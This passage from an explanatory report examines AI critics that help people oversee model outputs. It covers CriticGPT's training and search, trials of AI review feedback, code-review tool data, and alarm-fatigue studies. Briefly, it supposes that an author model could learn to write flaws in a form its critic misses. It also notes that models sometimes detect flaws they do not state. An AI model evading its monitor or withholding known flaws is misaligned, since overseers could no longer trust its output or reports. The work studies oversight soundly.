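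| Base rate | True objections per 1,000 outputs | False alarms per 1,000 outputs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 20% | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 1% | 8 | 198 | 4% |

A developer who tests this critic on outputs that are half flawed and half sound will find that four out of five of its objections are correct. If only 1% of outputs are flawed in practice, about one in 25 of its objections will be correct. For half of its objections to be correct at that rate, it would have to object to no more than 0.8% of sound outputs.

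Designers of collision warnings for cars face the same difficulty. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, point out that collisions are so rare that even a sensitive alarm with a low false-alarm rate will go off mostly when there is no danger.

*HALLMARK* (2026) reports similar figures for language models that check citations. If 2% of citations are bad, GPT-5.1 has a precision of 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 citations it flags are fine. Two DeepSeek models catch at least 89% of the bad citations but have a precision below 3%, because they also flag many good ones. The true base rate is uncertain, but it does not affect how the tools rank on precision, because the tool with the highest ratio of *h* to *f* has the highest precision at any base rate.

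Tests with an unrealistic share of flaws can also change how people behave. Strigini and colleagues describe a trial in which cancers were much more common than in the screened population, where the proportion was less than 1%, and warn that this may affect the readers' performance. Someone who expects a flaw in every second output will probably search harder than someone who has not seen one all week, so *v* may be lower in practice than in the test.

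### What 230 objections cost

The formula counts only the flaws caught, but false alarms can also lead the reviewer to reject sound outputs. If the reviewer believes one false alarm in ten, they reject 19 sound outputs to catch 16 more flaws. That may be worthwhile if a rejection means an hour of rework and a flaw means a security hole. If they believe every objection, they reject 190 sound outputs, which few teams would tolerate for long.

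Checking takes time even when the reviewer gets everything right. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), reviewers needed about 10 minutes on average to check a warning from software that looks for bugs without running the program, or about 3 minutes if a language model had explained the warning. At these speeds, checking 230 objections would take about 38 hours without explanations and 11.5 hours with them. That works out to about 2.4 hours or 43 minutes, respectively, for each of the 16 extra flaws.

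A fair test would give the unaided reviewer the same extra time, which is 38 hours across 1,000 outputs, or about 2.3 minutes each. If the reviewer would find 41 flaws alone with that extra time, the critic isn't worth using.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's rule for its automated code reviewer in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. The reviewer should make a comment only if the expected benefit exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm. At a precision of 17% and 10 minutes per check, a correct objection has to save nearly an hour of work to be worth making, even if false alarms do no other damage. They therefore accepted somewhat fewer hits in exchange for higher precision.

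However, the average checking time can be misleading. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz recalls several times when a comment from the code reviewer looked wrong until an hour of digging showed it was right. Someone who gives each objection ten minutes would have dismissed those comments, so spending less time on checks can lower *c*.

OpenAI's rule also applies to each comment separately and has no term for what happens when the critic makes no comment. The next table adds a quiet critic, also invented, which flags half of the flaws and only 10 sound outputs. The unaided reviewer still catches 25 flaws.

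| Critic | True objections | False alarms | Hours at 10 minutes each | Flaws caught by a careful reviewer | Flaws caught if the reviewer finds 10% of those the critic missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong but noisy | 40 | 190 | 38 | 41 | 37 |
| Weak and noisy | 15 | 190 | 34 | 31 | 17 |
| Quiet | 25 | 10 | 6 | 35 | 25 |

The quiet critic seems the most efficient choice for a careful reviewer, who finds 10 extra flaws for 6 hours of checking. But it leaves 25 flaws unflagged, and a reviewer who stops looking for those gains nothing from using the critic. A quieter critic therefore saves time but leaves more flaws for the reviewer to find, while its higher precision gives the reviewer more reason to trust it.

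### When critic and reviewer miss the same flaws

So far, we have assumed that the reviewer alone would catch half of the flaws the critic flags and half of those it misses. That is unlikely if the reviewer and the critic tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose the weak critic flags mostly obvious flaws, and the reviewer alone would catch 85% of the flaws it flags. The reviewer still catches 25 flaws alone, so they must catch only 35% of the flaws the critic misses.

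The gain is now 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.85) = 0.015, or less than one flaw, compared with 6 before. The critic still breaks even at a *v* of 33%, but the reviewer now starts from 35% instead of 50%, so a drop of about two points eliminates the benefit. If the critic instead specialised in flaws that the reviewer catches only 30% of the time, the gain would be 9 flaws. Two critics with the same hit rate and precision can therefore differ greatly in value.

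*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) presents a general theory of this effect. It models a person and a machine as two noisy sources of evidence and estimates how strongly their judgments are correlated across cases with the same right answer. When both are equally accurate, combining them multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by √(2/(1 + ρ)), where ρ is the correlation. The improvement over either one alone is 41% if ρ is 0, about 20% if it is 0.4, 8% if it is 0.7, and zero if it is 1.

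To test the theory, the researchers had 145 people and several neural networks sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as cats and ovens. The correlation was around 0.4 between a person and a network, around 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two networks. Because of the lower correlation between people and networks, adding a network to a person could improve accuracy more than adding a second person, even if the network was less accurate than the person. However, a mixed pair beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks only when the person and the network performed at similar levels.

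More recent language models also seem to make somewhat different mistakes from people. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between human and model errors, and 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's. On 12.7% of questions, people working alone were right and Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that only 8.9% of items in a different set of tasks offered this opportunity to improve on the model.

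It is hard to know whether to trust the human or the AI. Steyvers and colleagues combined their answers using a statistical model trained on examples with known solutions, so nobody had to decide whether to believe the AI's advice. When Shi and colleagues tried automatic rules for choosing between the human answer and the AI's, the rules did no better on average than the more accurate of the two alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had more success with fact-checking, because their model's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. They used human ratings only where that confidence was low, and reached 89.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the model alone and 80.6% for the human majority.

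Deciding whether to use a critic is harder when the reviewer doesn't know how good it is. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) studied when a forecaster is guaranteed to benefit from an AI of unknown quality. If the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors are not positively correlated with the forecaster's, giving its forecast a small weight is guaranteed to reduce the average squared error. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when the AI is accurate enough, and the forecaster inaccurate enough, to outweigh the correlation. In real forecasts, they found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated. Telling the models to look for factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

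People can also mistake an AI's agreement for new confirmation when it rests on evidence they have already seen. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one flags a patient, the probability of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient independently, it is 83.1%. But if the AI only repeats what the doctor has already seen in the same X-ray, the probability stays at 6.5%.

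Treating such agreement as independent evidence is called correlation neglect. In Amin and colleagues' model, it can make people's decisions worse than they would be without the AI, even though the AI's advice contains some new information. A reviewer is most at risk when they already vaguely suspect a line of code and the critic objects to it for the same superficial reason. They may then reject sound code with great confidence.

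### Reviewers learn, and so do author models

The arithmetic assumes that each output has at most one flaw, that all flaws are equally serious, and that an objection to a flawed output identifies the actual flaw. It also ignores the possibility, raised by the experiment with pilot candidates, that a mistaken objection sends people back to the material, where they find the real problem.

The formula also treats the reviewer's abilities as fixed. In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, raters improved with practice until even the most useful help, evidence shown without a verdict, no longer made them more accurate. Help that pushed them towards an answer became harmful. Practice raises *u* and *v*₀, so a critic that helped a reviewer in the first week may hinder them by the third month.

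The critic's hit rate can also change if developers use its objections to train the author model. Suppose training removes 90% of the flaws that the strong critic would have flagged and none of the others. Only 14 of the original 50 flaws remain, but the critic now flags just 4 of those, or 29%, and still raises almost 200 false alarms. A reviewer who learned to trust unflagged work when the critic caught 80% of flaws is now relying on a critic similar to the weak one.

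This would happen even without deception by the author model. It would be worse if the model learned to write the same flaws in a form the critic doesn't recognise. There would still be 50 flaws, but the critic would flag only 4.

OpenAI has reason to watch for this, because the same underlying model writes the code and reviews it. Trębacz and colleagues say they have no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to avoid its own checks. As one substitute, they compared how often authors changed their code in response to the reviewer's comments. This happened 46% of the time for code written entirely by AI and 53% of the time for code written by people, and they concluded that the reviewer was similarly effective on both. But this rate covers only the comments the reviewer made, so it could stay the same even if the reviewer missed more flaws.

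## Do AI critics help people find more flaws?

People who see an AI critic's objections usually report more flaws than people working alone, and at least some of the extra flaws are real. It is much less certain that the critics improve oversight decisions. Most of the experiments used only flawed outputs, so reviewers could not wrongly reject a sound one, and most company reports count comments instead of correct verdicts.

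### Summaries with planted flaws

For the experiment behind OpenAI's 2022 post on AI-written critiques, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022) trained models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the story takes place inside a video game.

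Paid labelers wrote critiques of the model's summaries, and the researchers trained the model to imitate those critiques. They repeated both steps over several rounds. In the experiment, labelers had to write as many criticisms of a summary as they could. For each summary, one labeler worked alone and another saw up to eight critiques from the model, with a button to copy any of them into their answer.

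The labelers with help wrote about 50% more criticisms in roughly the same time. They mostly copied the AI's critiques, editing only 15% of the ones they used. Most of the extra criticisms concerned minor problems, though the number of serious ones also rose. Labelers working alone criticised 54% of the model-written summaries and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, while those with help criticised 78% and gave an average of 4.9.

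Harsher ratings aren't necessarily more accurate. The critic had to produce a critique even for a perfect summary, and nobody had established which summaries were good. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell a valid criticism of a poor summary from a misleading criticism of a good one.

The researchers partly solved this problem by asking people to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-notice flaw, then check whether other labelers had found it. Labelers working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, and those with help found it 45% of the time. This is the paper's most convincing result because the flaw was there whether or not the critic mentioned it.

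The writers also judged 71% of the other criticisms from labelers with help to be valid, compared with 73% of those from labelers without help, so precision hardly changed. But labelers with help made more criticisms overall. The number of valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that mistaken ones rose too, from about 0.23 to 0.39. Getting more of both is useful if someone later checks each criticism, but less so if every criticism lowers the rating.

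### Flaws that the model detected but did not state

In this paper, OpenAI also found that its models recognised flaws better than they described them. Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of choosing between two answers to the same question. One was to ask the model for a yes-or-no judgment on whether each answer was flawed, and keep the answer it rated less likely to be flawed. The other was to have the model write a critique of each answer, let people judge how serious any valid criticism was, and keep the answer with the less serious problem. If the yes-or-no judgments lead to better choices, the critiques must be leaving out something useful.

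This was the case for summaries, and the gap was about as large for big models as for small ones. The gap also appeared on a type of logic puzzle, but on addition and reading comprehension, the critiques led to better choices.

The gap does not prove that the models withheld flaws. The researchers point out that a model might recognise a labeler's writing style and guess that this person's summaries tend to be poor, without having found anything wrong with the current one. Either way, at least on summaries, a critique that mentions no serious problem gives a reviewer weaker evidence of quality than the model's yes-or-no judgment might have.

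### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

A critic that learns by imitation is unlikely to make a criticism that none of its labelers would have written. For CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues therefore added reinforcement learning, and they moved from summaries to code. Most of the training data came from the following procedure:

1. A contractor takes code written by ChatGPT and inserts a subtle bug. They then describe the bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's work.
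2. Models write several critiques of the altered code. The same contractor compares three of these with their own description of the bug, and rates each one on its errors and omissions as well as its overall quality.
3. The researchers train a reward model to predict the contractors' overall rankings, and then train the critic to earn high predicted rankings.
4. When the finished critic reviews new code, a search procedure generates 28 candidate critiques and selects one by its predicted score and its number of objections.

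In the file-path example, a contractor might take a function that compares whole folder names and change it to compare only the first characters. They would then know that a critique mentioning `/safedir_old` deserves a high rating, even if its prose is dull.

Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the code had no planted bug, and critics trained only on comparisons of unaltered code did far worse in the researchers' automated tests. But McAleese and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also taught CriticGPT to omit many types of error that contractors had rarely planted. A developer who copies this method should check which kinds of flaw the contractors tend to think of, because the critic is likely to miss the rest.

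### People and CriticGPT together

To test CriticGPT with people, McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to review code from ChatGPT. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. They could run the code and consult manuals. Some contractors were given a form that already contained CriticGPT's critique, and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. Other contractors then rated the finished critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

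Contractors using CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, meaning their critiques were less likely to leave out a severe problem. Raters preferred the critiques written with CriticGPT's help in 60% of comparisons. However, these critiques were no more comprehensive than those CriticGPT wrote by itself, which beat unaided contractors' critiques in 63% of comparisons.

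Contractors working with CriticGPT improved its critiques mainly by removing mistakes. Their critiques contained fewer invented problems and nitpicks than CriticGPT's own, but more than those of people working alone. This matches how the contractors used the form, where they often kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments but seldom added any. A reviewer who only deletes comments can raise precision but can't find anything the critic missed. The form may have encouraged this, because someone who starts from a finished critique may feel that the searching is done.

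CriticGPT's advantage over people also depends on which people it is compared with. McAleese and colleagues think some programmers could surely beat it. The contractors wrote fewer comments when they had no help, and some didn't know the software libraries used in the code. A specialist in those libraries might gain less from the critic.

All the code in this comparison contained a bug that a person had already noticed during ordinary rating work. The study therefore measured how complete and accurate the critiques were, but not whether contractors would wrongly reject sound code. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training data, but warned that this might be false because a critic that removes some human biases may introduce consistent new ones.

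An appendix describes an experiment that did measure correct decisions. The researchers collected pairs of solutions to difficult programming-contest problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one, could not run the code, and saw an AI critique of each solution. Accuracy rose slightly with the critiques, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the researchers called the results "broadly negative".

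The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computing power for the task. The author model needed many attempts to find a correct solution to such a hard problem, but the critic got only one attempt and missed the resulting bugs. The format may not have helped either, because criticism of both solutions gives the contractor little reason to prefer one. The experiment shows that a reviewer can receive plenty of criticism without making better choices, but it is weak evidence about the critics of 2026 because it used an early critic without the search procedure.

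### Second opinions on "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had already rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they lowered the rating by a similar amount only 6% of the time.

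This does not mean that the critic made people four times as good at spotting flaws. The 24% covers only the answers that CriticGPT flagged, while the 6% comes from "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT is any good at picking out bad answers, contractors would mark down a larger share of the flagged ones even without reading its criticism.

The table shows two ways to arrive at the same percentages. It assumes, purely for illustration, that CriticGPT flagged 200 of 1,000 "flawless" answers.

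| | Flagged answers marked down without the critique | Flagged answers marked down with the critique | Unflagged answers marked down without a critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CriticGPT picks out bad answers, but its text changes nothing** | 48 of 200 | 48 of 200 | 12 of 800 |
| **CriticGPT flags answers at random, but its text changes people's ratings** | 12 of 200 | 48 of 200 | 48 of 800 |

In both rows, contractors mark down 24% of flagged answers when they see the critique, and 6% of all answers when they don't. If the top row is right, a company could use CriticGPT to choose which answers need a second rating, without showing anyone the critique. If the bottom row is right, the critique changes 36 verdicts, but we don't know how many of those changes are correct. The critique will have helped some contractors notice a real flaw, but others may have believed a confident description of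 a flaw that did not exist.

The result probably reflects a mixture of selection, real help and persuasion. To separate these, researchers would need to have people re-rate the flagged answers without the critique, and have experts decide which answers were really flawed. The result still suggests that a single "flawless" rating is unreliable, because even without a critique, a second contractor strongly disagreed about one time in 17.

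### A controlled test with developers

An independent experiment found less benefit. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted issues in short Python and Java programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. The developers worked alone in a third of the reviews and started from a review by ChatGPT (then using GPT-4) in another third. In the rest, they started from a review that the researchers had written to list every planted issue but presented as the work of an AI.

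Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported an average of 11.8 issues, compared with 7.7 for developers working alone. But both groups found a median of 50% of the planted issues. The additional issues ChatGPT suggested tended to be less severe than the planted ones. For example, it suggested adding more comments to fairly self-explanatory code, but missed that a function for converting numbers to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of 16. With only 24 reviews in each group, the experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

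ChatGPT's reviews covered 42% of the planted issues on average. If developers kept nearly all of these objections, they found only about one in seven of the remaining issues themselves. This estimate is rough because it combines an average with a median, but it is far below the 50% that unaided developers found. ChatGPT may have flagged mainly issues that developers would have found anyway, or developers may have searched less once they had a review.

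Some evidence suggests that people search less widely when they have an AI critique. The unaided developers commented on 484 different lines of code in total, while those with ChatGPT's review commented on 371, because they tended to stay on the lines it had flagged. This is a particular problem for a team that relies on a second reviewer to catch what the first one missed, because reviewers who start from the same critique are likely to inspect the same lines.

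Developers with the complete review reported nearly all the planted issues, so they were willing to accept correct objections. But they saved no time, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. As in the CriticGPT study, the researchers measured whether people found known flaws and did not ask them to accept or reject programs from a mix of sound and flawed ones.

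### Feedback on peer reviews

The largest randomised trial of AI feedback to reviewers took place at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 reviews for feedback from a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5. The system criticised the reviews, not the papers. It looked for vague comments, unprofessional remarks and questions that the paper already answered, and the researchers designed it not to suggest new criticisms. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on the language model Llama. After the feedback pointed to existing results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

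Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reports, compared with 9% in the control group. Those who revised after feedback added an average of 80 words. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reports with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But the sample included only reports by reviewers who had followed most of the advice, so this result is weak evidence about the average report.

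Random assignment makes it fairly clear that the feedback caused people to edit their reports, but not that they judged the papers more accurately. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, not a significant difference. Even a large difference would have been hard to interpret, because nobody knew which papers deserved acceptance. Decisions could also have improved without changing the acceptance rate, if reviewers accepted some better papers in place of worse ones.

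*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at another machine-learning conference, ICML 2026, that compared a ban on language models with a policy that allowed limited use. The choice of policy had almost no effect on paper scores or final decisions, although reviews were slightly longer under the permissive policy. That policy let reviewers use models to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to look for weaknesses, so the trial did not test AI critics. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported a forbidden use.

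AI critics might help reviewers more by critiquing the papers themselves. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier conference experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted into a paper, while GPT-4 could find certain inserted flaws. Neither the ICLR trial nor the ICML trial gave reviewers AI critiques of the papers.

### Code-review critics in daily use

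Companies that use AI critics on their own code have mostly published data on review comments and how people react to them. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced its critic. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the critic's findings as incorrect. In one case, the critic flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped a service from authenticating its users. The engineer fixed it and said they would not have caught it alone.

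That critic clearly found at least one serious fault that a person would have let through. The percentages are harder to interpret. An engineer who thinks a comment is wrong may ignore it instead of marking it, so the share marked incorrect could be much smaller than the share that is incorrect. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues measured the share of comments that led to code changes. This measure has the opposite bias, because it counts every ignored comment against the critic.

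Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI say that fewer merged changes have later needed bug fixes, as one would expect if reviewers were making better decisions. But they give no figures and describe no comparison group, and improvements in the models that write the code could have produced the same trend. In a survey in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), 14 of 22 developers thought that automated reviews had slightly improved their code, though three thought that the reviews had slightly slowed development.

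An AI critic can make mostly useful comments and still miss most bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested critics on 174 past code changes, each of which had introduced a known bug. AI judges rated 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known bugs. The best of the other systems found about a third. Some of the useful comments may have described other real bugs, because the benchmark recorded only one per change. Even so, a team that judged a critic only by whether its developers found the comments useful could easily overestimate how many bugs the critic catches.

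Newer critics do much better on a similar test. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) measured how often a critic's five most important comments included a bug confirmed by people. On public projects, the best score rose from 47.7% with a model from February 2026 to 71.9% with one from July. Scores were up to 25.5% lower on private company code. The researchers attribute part of the drop to bugs that a critic can confirm only if it knows more about the project. The public projects may also have been in the models' training data, while the private code certainly was not.

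Yang and colleagues tested the critics without human reviewers, but two of their figures suggest how much a reviewer could gain or lose by using a critic. The best critic found 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after merging the change into the project. Any human review of the change had missed these bugs, so a reviewer who checked the critic's objections could have stopped many of them. The same critic found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging, so a reviewer who relied on the critic alone would miss about a fifth of them.

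## What happens when a critic raises too many objections?

The easiest way to make a critic catch more flaws is to let it raise more objections. A critic allowed only one objection to the file-path function might pick the wrong line. With ten, it will probably flag the path test in line 12, but it will also complain about variable names and perhaps report a bug that doesn't exist. McAleese and colleagues saw this pattern throughout their work on CriticGPT. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

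### How CriticGPT's search sets the length of a critique

Reinforcement learning had made CriticGPT cautious. It made fewer false claims than ordinary ChatGPT, but on bugs that people had found in ChatGPT's code, it could also be less thorough. The researchers' search procedure counters this by pushing the model to keep objecting. Each critique consists of passages quoted from the answer, with a comment on what is wrong with each. The search works as follows:

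1. The program begins the critique with the marker that opens a quotation, so the model has to pick a passage and comment on it. The model writes four alternative continuations.
2. The reward model from CriticGPT's training scores all four, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the end of each surviving critique and adds another opening marker, which forces a further objection. The model writes four continuations of each, which makes eight new critiques, and the program again keeps the best two.
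4. The program repeats step 3 twice more. That makes 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidates in all.
5. From all 28, the program picks the critique with the highest total of reward score plus a fixed bonus for each quoted passage.

The size of the bonus decides how long the chosen critique tends to be. In this invented example, each bonus selects a different critique:

| Candidate | Objections | Reward score | Total with no bonus | Total with a bonus of 0.2 | Total with a bonus of 0.5 |
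|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.0 | **1.0** | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| B | 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | **1.5** | 2.7 |
| C | 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 | **2.8** |

The bonus is the same for an invented bug as for a real one, so only the reward score limits false alarms. McAleese and colleagues tried four bonuses, which produced an average of two, three, four and five objections per critique, and used the one that averaged four as their standard setting. A developer can change the bonus without retraining the critic.

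Like an assigned devil's advocate, a critic that uses this search cannot approve code by staying silent, because step 1 forces it to object.

The researchers then plotted how thorough the critiques were against how often they contained invented problems or nitpicks. Across the settings, more thorough critiques also contained more of these spurious claims. Ordinary ChatGPT became more thorough with the same search but never reached a low rate of spurious claims. Training therefore gave CriticGPT better tradeoffs, and the bonus only selects one of them. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques achieved a better tradeoff than CriticGPT did alone at any setting.

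McAleese and colleagues say they do not know which point on the curve is best for reviewers. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of training data with each setting and compare the resulting models, which was too expensive. The best point probably depends on the reviewer. Someone who checks every objection and deletes the bad ones can use a long list, while someone who skims may do better with a short one.

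### Alarms that go off too often

Designers of alarms face the same choice between false alarms and misses, and psychologists have studied how people react to each. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish compliance, the tendency to act when the alarm sounds, from reliance, the tendency to do nothing while it is silent, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance.

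Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students; a journal version followed in 2007. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was hard to read, and pressed a key if the gauge left its safe range. This happened in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that were right in 60% of trials:

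- The first alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials.
- The second never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

Although the students knew which kind of error to expect, those with the false alarms were worse at telling failures from normal readings than those with no alarm. When the alarm correctly signaled a failure, they took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.91 seconds for students with no alarm and 0.41 seconds for students with a perfect alarm.

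This is the "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms make people slower to act on true ones or lead them to ignore alarms altogether. Here the false alarms mostly slowed the students down. The students still accepted 93% of the true alarms, apparently after checking the gauge, but they also accepted 35% of the false ones.

The second alarm was less harmful. Students trusted it when it sounded, responding in 0.37 seconds, and found about 95% of the failures it missed. Their overall ability to detect failures did not differ significantly from that of students without an alarm.

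False alarms also affected what people did when the alarm was silent. The first alarm never missed a failure, so students who had it could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet before any alarm sounded, they did worse at the joystick task than students who had no alarm, which suggests they kept checking the gauge. Dixon and colleagues think this may be because the alarm interrupted people far more often, and because a false alarm is obvious at once, whereas a miss can go unnoticed. People may therefore conclude that the whole device is unreliable, even when it is silent.

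The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because each group had about eight students. But Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) found a similar delay in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, which tracked people's eyes during simulated drone flights. People whose alarm was prone to false alerts were slower to look at the instruments after it sounded.

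Misses are not always preferable to false alerts. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a paper on warnings about nearby aircraft, an alarm with four false alerts for every miss improved performance. Perhaps pilots tolerate a false alert more easily when they can see the aircraft that set it off.

### Is there a minimum reliability?

Wickens and Dixon pooled earlier experiments in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007) and estimated that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than no aid. The gauge experiment fits this estimate, since the two groups with 60% reliable alarms did worse on average than the group without an alarm. But the two alarms had quite different effects despite being equally reliable, so reliability alone doesn't determine an alarm's effect.

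The 70% figure is even less useful for critics. Reliability here means the share of all cases in which the alarm is right, whether it sounds or stays silent. The strong critic from the earlier calculation correctly judges 80% of flawed outputs and 80% of sound ones, so it is 80% reliable at any base rate. Yet when only 1% of outputs are flawed, nearly all its objections are false alarms. A critic that never objected would be 99% reliable at that base rate but would catch no flaws.

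In the alarm experiments, as in code review, people have limited attention, other work to do and repeated experience of the same aid. But an alarm only indicates that something may be wrong, while an objection gives a reason, so a reviewer can dismiss an absurd one in seconds and still take the next one seriously. Checking a plausible objection to code may take ten minutes, though, while glancing at the gauge takes a second or two. The students also learned after every trial whether they had been right. A reviewer who wrongly dismisses an objection may never find out, and so may go on ignoring a critic that deserves more attention. The cry-wolf effect probably occurs with critics too, but it may be larger or smaller than in the alarm experiments.

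### What developers do with AI review comments

Developers mostly ignored the comments of early AI code reviewers on GitHub. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, compared about 4,500 comments from four AI tools with 1,166 human comments in the same projects. Developers made the suggested change, at least in part, after 60% of the human comments, but after only 0.9% to 19.2% of the AI comments, depending on the tool. They acted more often on comments from tools that addressed specific blocks of changed code than on comments from tools that reviewed a whole file at once. About 40% of comments from the most widely used tool contained no specific suggestion.

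Newer tools seem to do much better. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 AI comments on public Python projects. Project members had marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's.

Of 15,652 unresolved comments, only 1,056 (about 7%) received any reply, so whoever builds the critic usually can't tell whether people rejected an objection or never read it. In a sample of 470 discussions, 112 developers explained that they had written the code that way on purpose, 67 said that the AI was wrong, and 114 had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved. Ignored comments were somewhat longer than useful ones, with a median of 405 characters against 356, but length explained very little. Comments that included a ready-made code change were useful more often (75.5%, compared with 64.6% of the rest).

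Marking a comment "resolved" may only mean that someone clicked a button. Another common measure, the share of flagged lines that later changed, can also mislead. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that wrongly accepts a quantity of −3. A programmer reformats the line, which makes the comment outdated, but the function still accepts −3. In artificial code histories built to test this, a rule that treated outdated comments as resolved was wrong in almost three-quarters of the cases where the flaw remained. The error rate may be much lower in real projects, but developers of critics shouldn't assume that the share of comments resolved is the share of flaws fixed.

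For *CodeReviewBench*, the largest dataset, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) collected more than 500,000 merged changes that AI tools had reviewed. They used later code changes and comments to judge whether developers acted on a suggestion. In over half of the merged changes, nobody committed code or commented after the AI's review. This could mean that the review was useless or that nobody looked at it.

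Zhang and colleagues excluded these changes when they ranked the tools. Developers acted on 75.5% of suggestions from the tool with the highest precision. The tool with the best coverage identified 49.9% of the issues that developers went on to address. Tools that made more comments had better coverage but also made more weak suggestions that developers ignored, a tradeoff similar to CriticGPT's. Most of the researchers work for Martian, which runs the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools it ranks. However, their precision figures have some outside support, since they broadly agreed with experts' ratings of the comments.

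Existing evidence suggests, but doesn't show, that a long list of comments makes developers ignore good objections. The most direct evidence is in *BitsAI-CR* (2025), which describes an AI reviewer used in industry. The tool's builders found through analysis and user studies that people faced with many comments tended to ignore all of them, so they prioritized precision over coverage. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 98 abandoned code changes that only AI tools had reviewed. In 59 of them, at most 30% of the comments were useful. The paper attributes the abandonment to noise, but poor code could have caused both the weak comments and the abandonment. An experiment that randomly varied the number of comments would be more convincing.

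Developers also complain about what AI reviewers leave out. In the *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) survey, the most common problem was incomplete AI comments, which 54% encountered at least half the time. Only 11% had scaled back AI review because of negative feedback. A team that shortens the list of comments to reduce noise may worsen incompleteness, the more common problem.

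### Setting a threshold by cost

The most principled way to shorten the list is to weigh costs, as OpenAI's rule for its code reviewer does. A simple version of such a rule gives a threshold. Suppose the critic estimates that an objection has a probability *p* of being correct. Let *M* be the loss from withholding a correct objection, and *F* the cost of showing a false one. The critic should show the objection if

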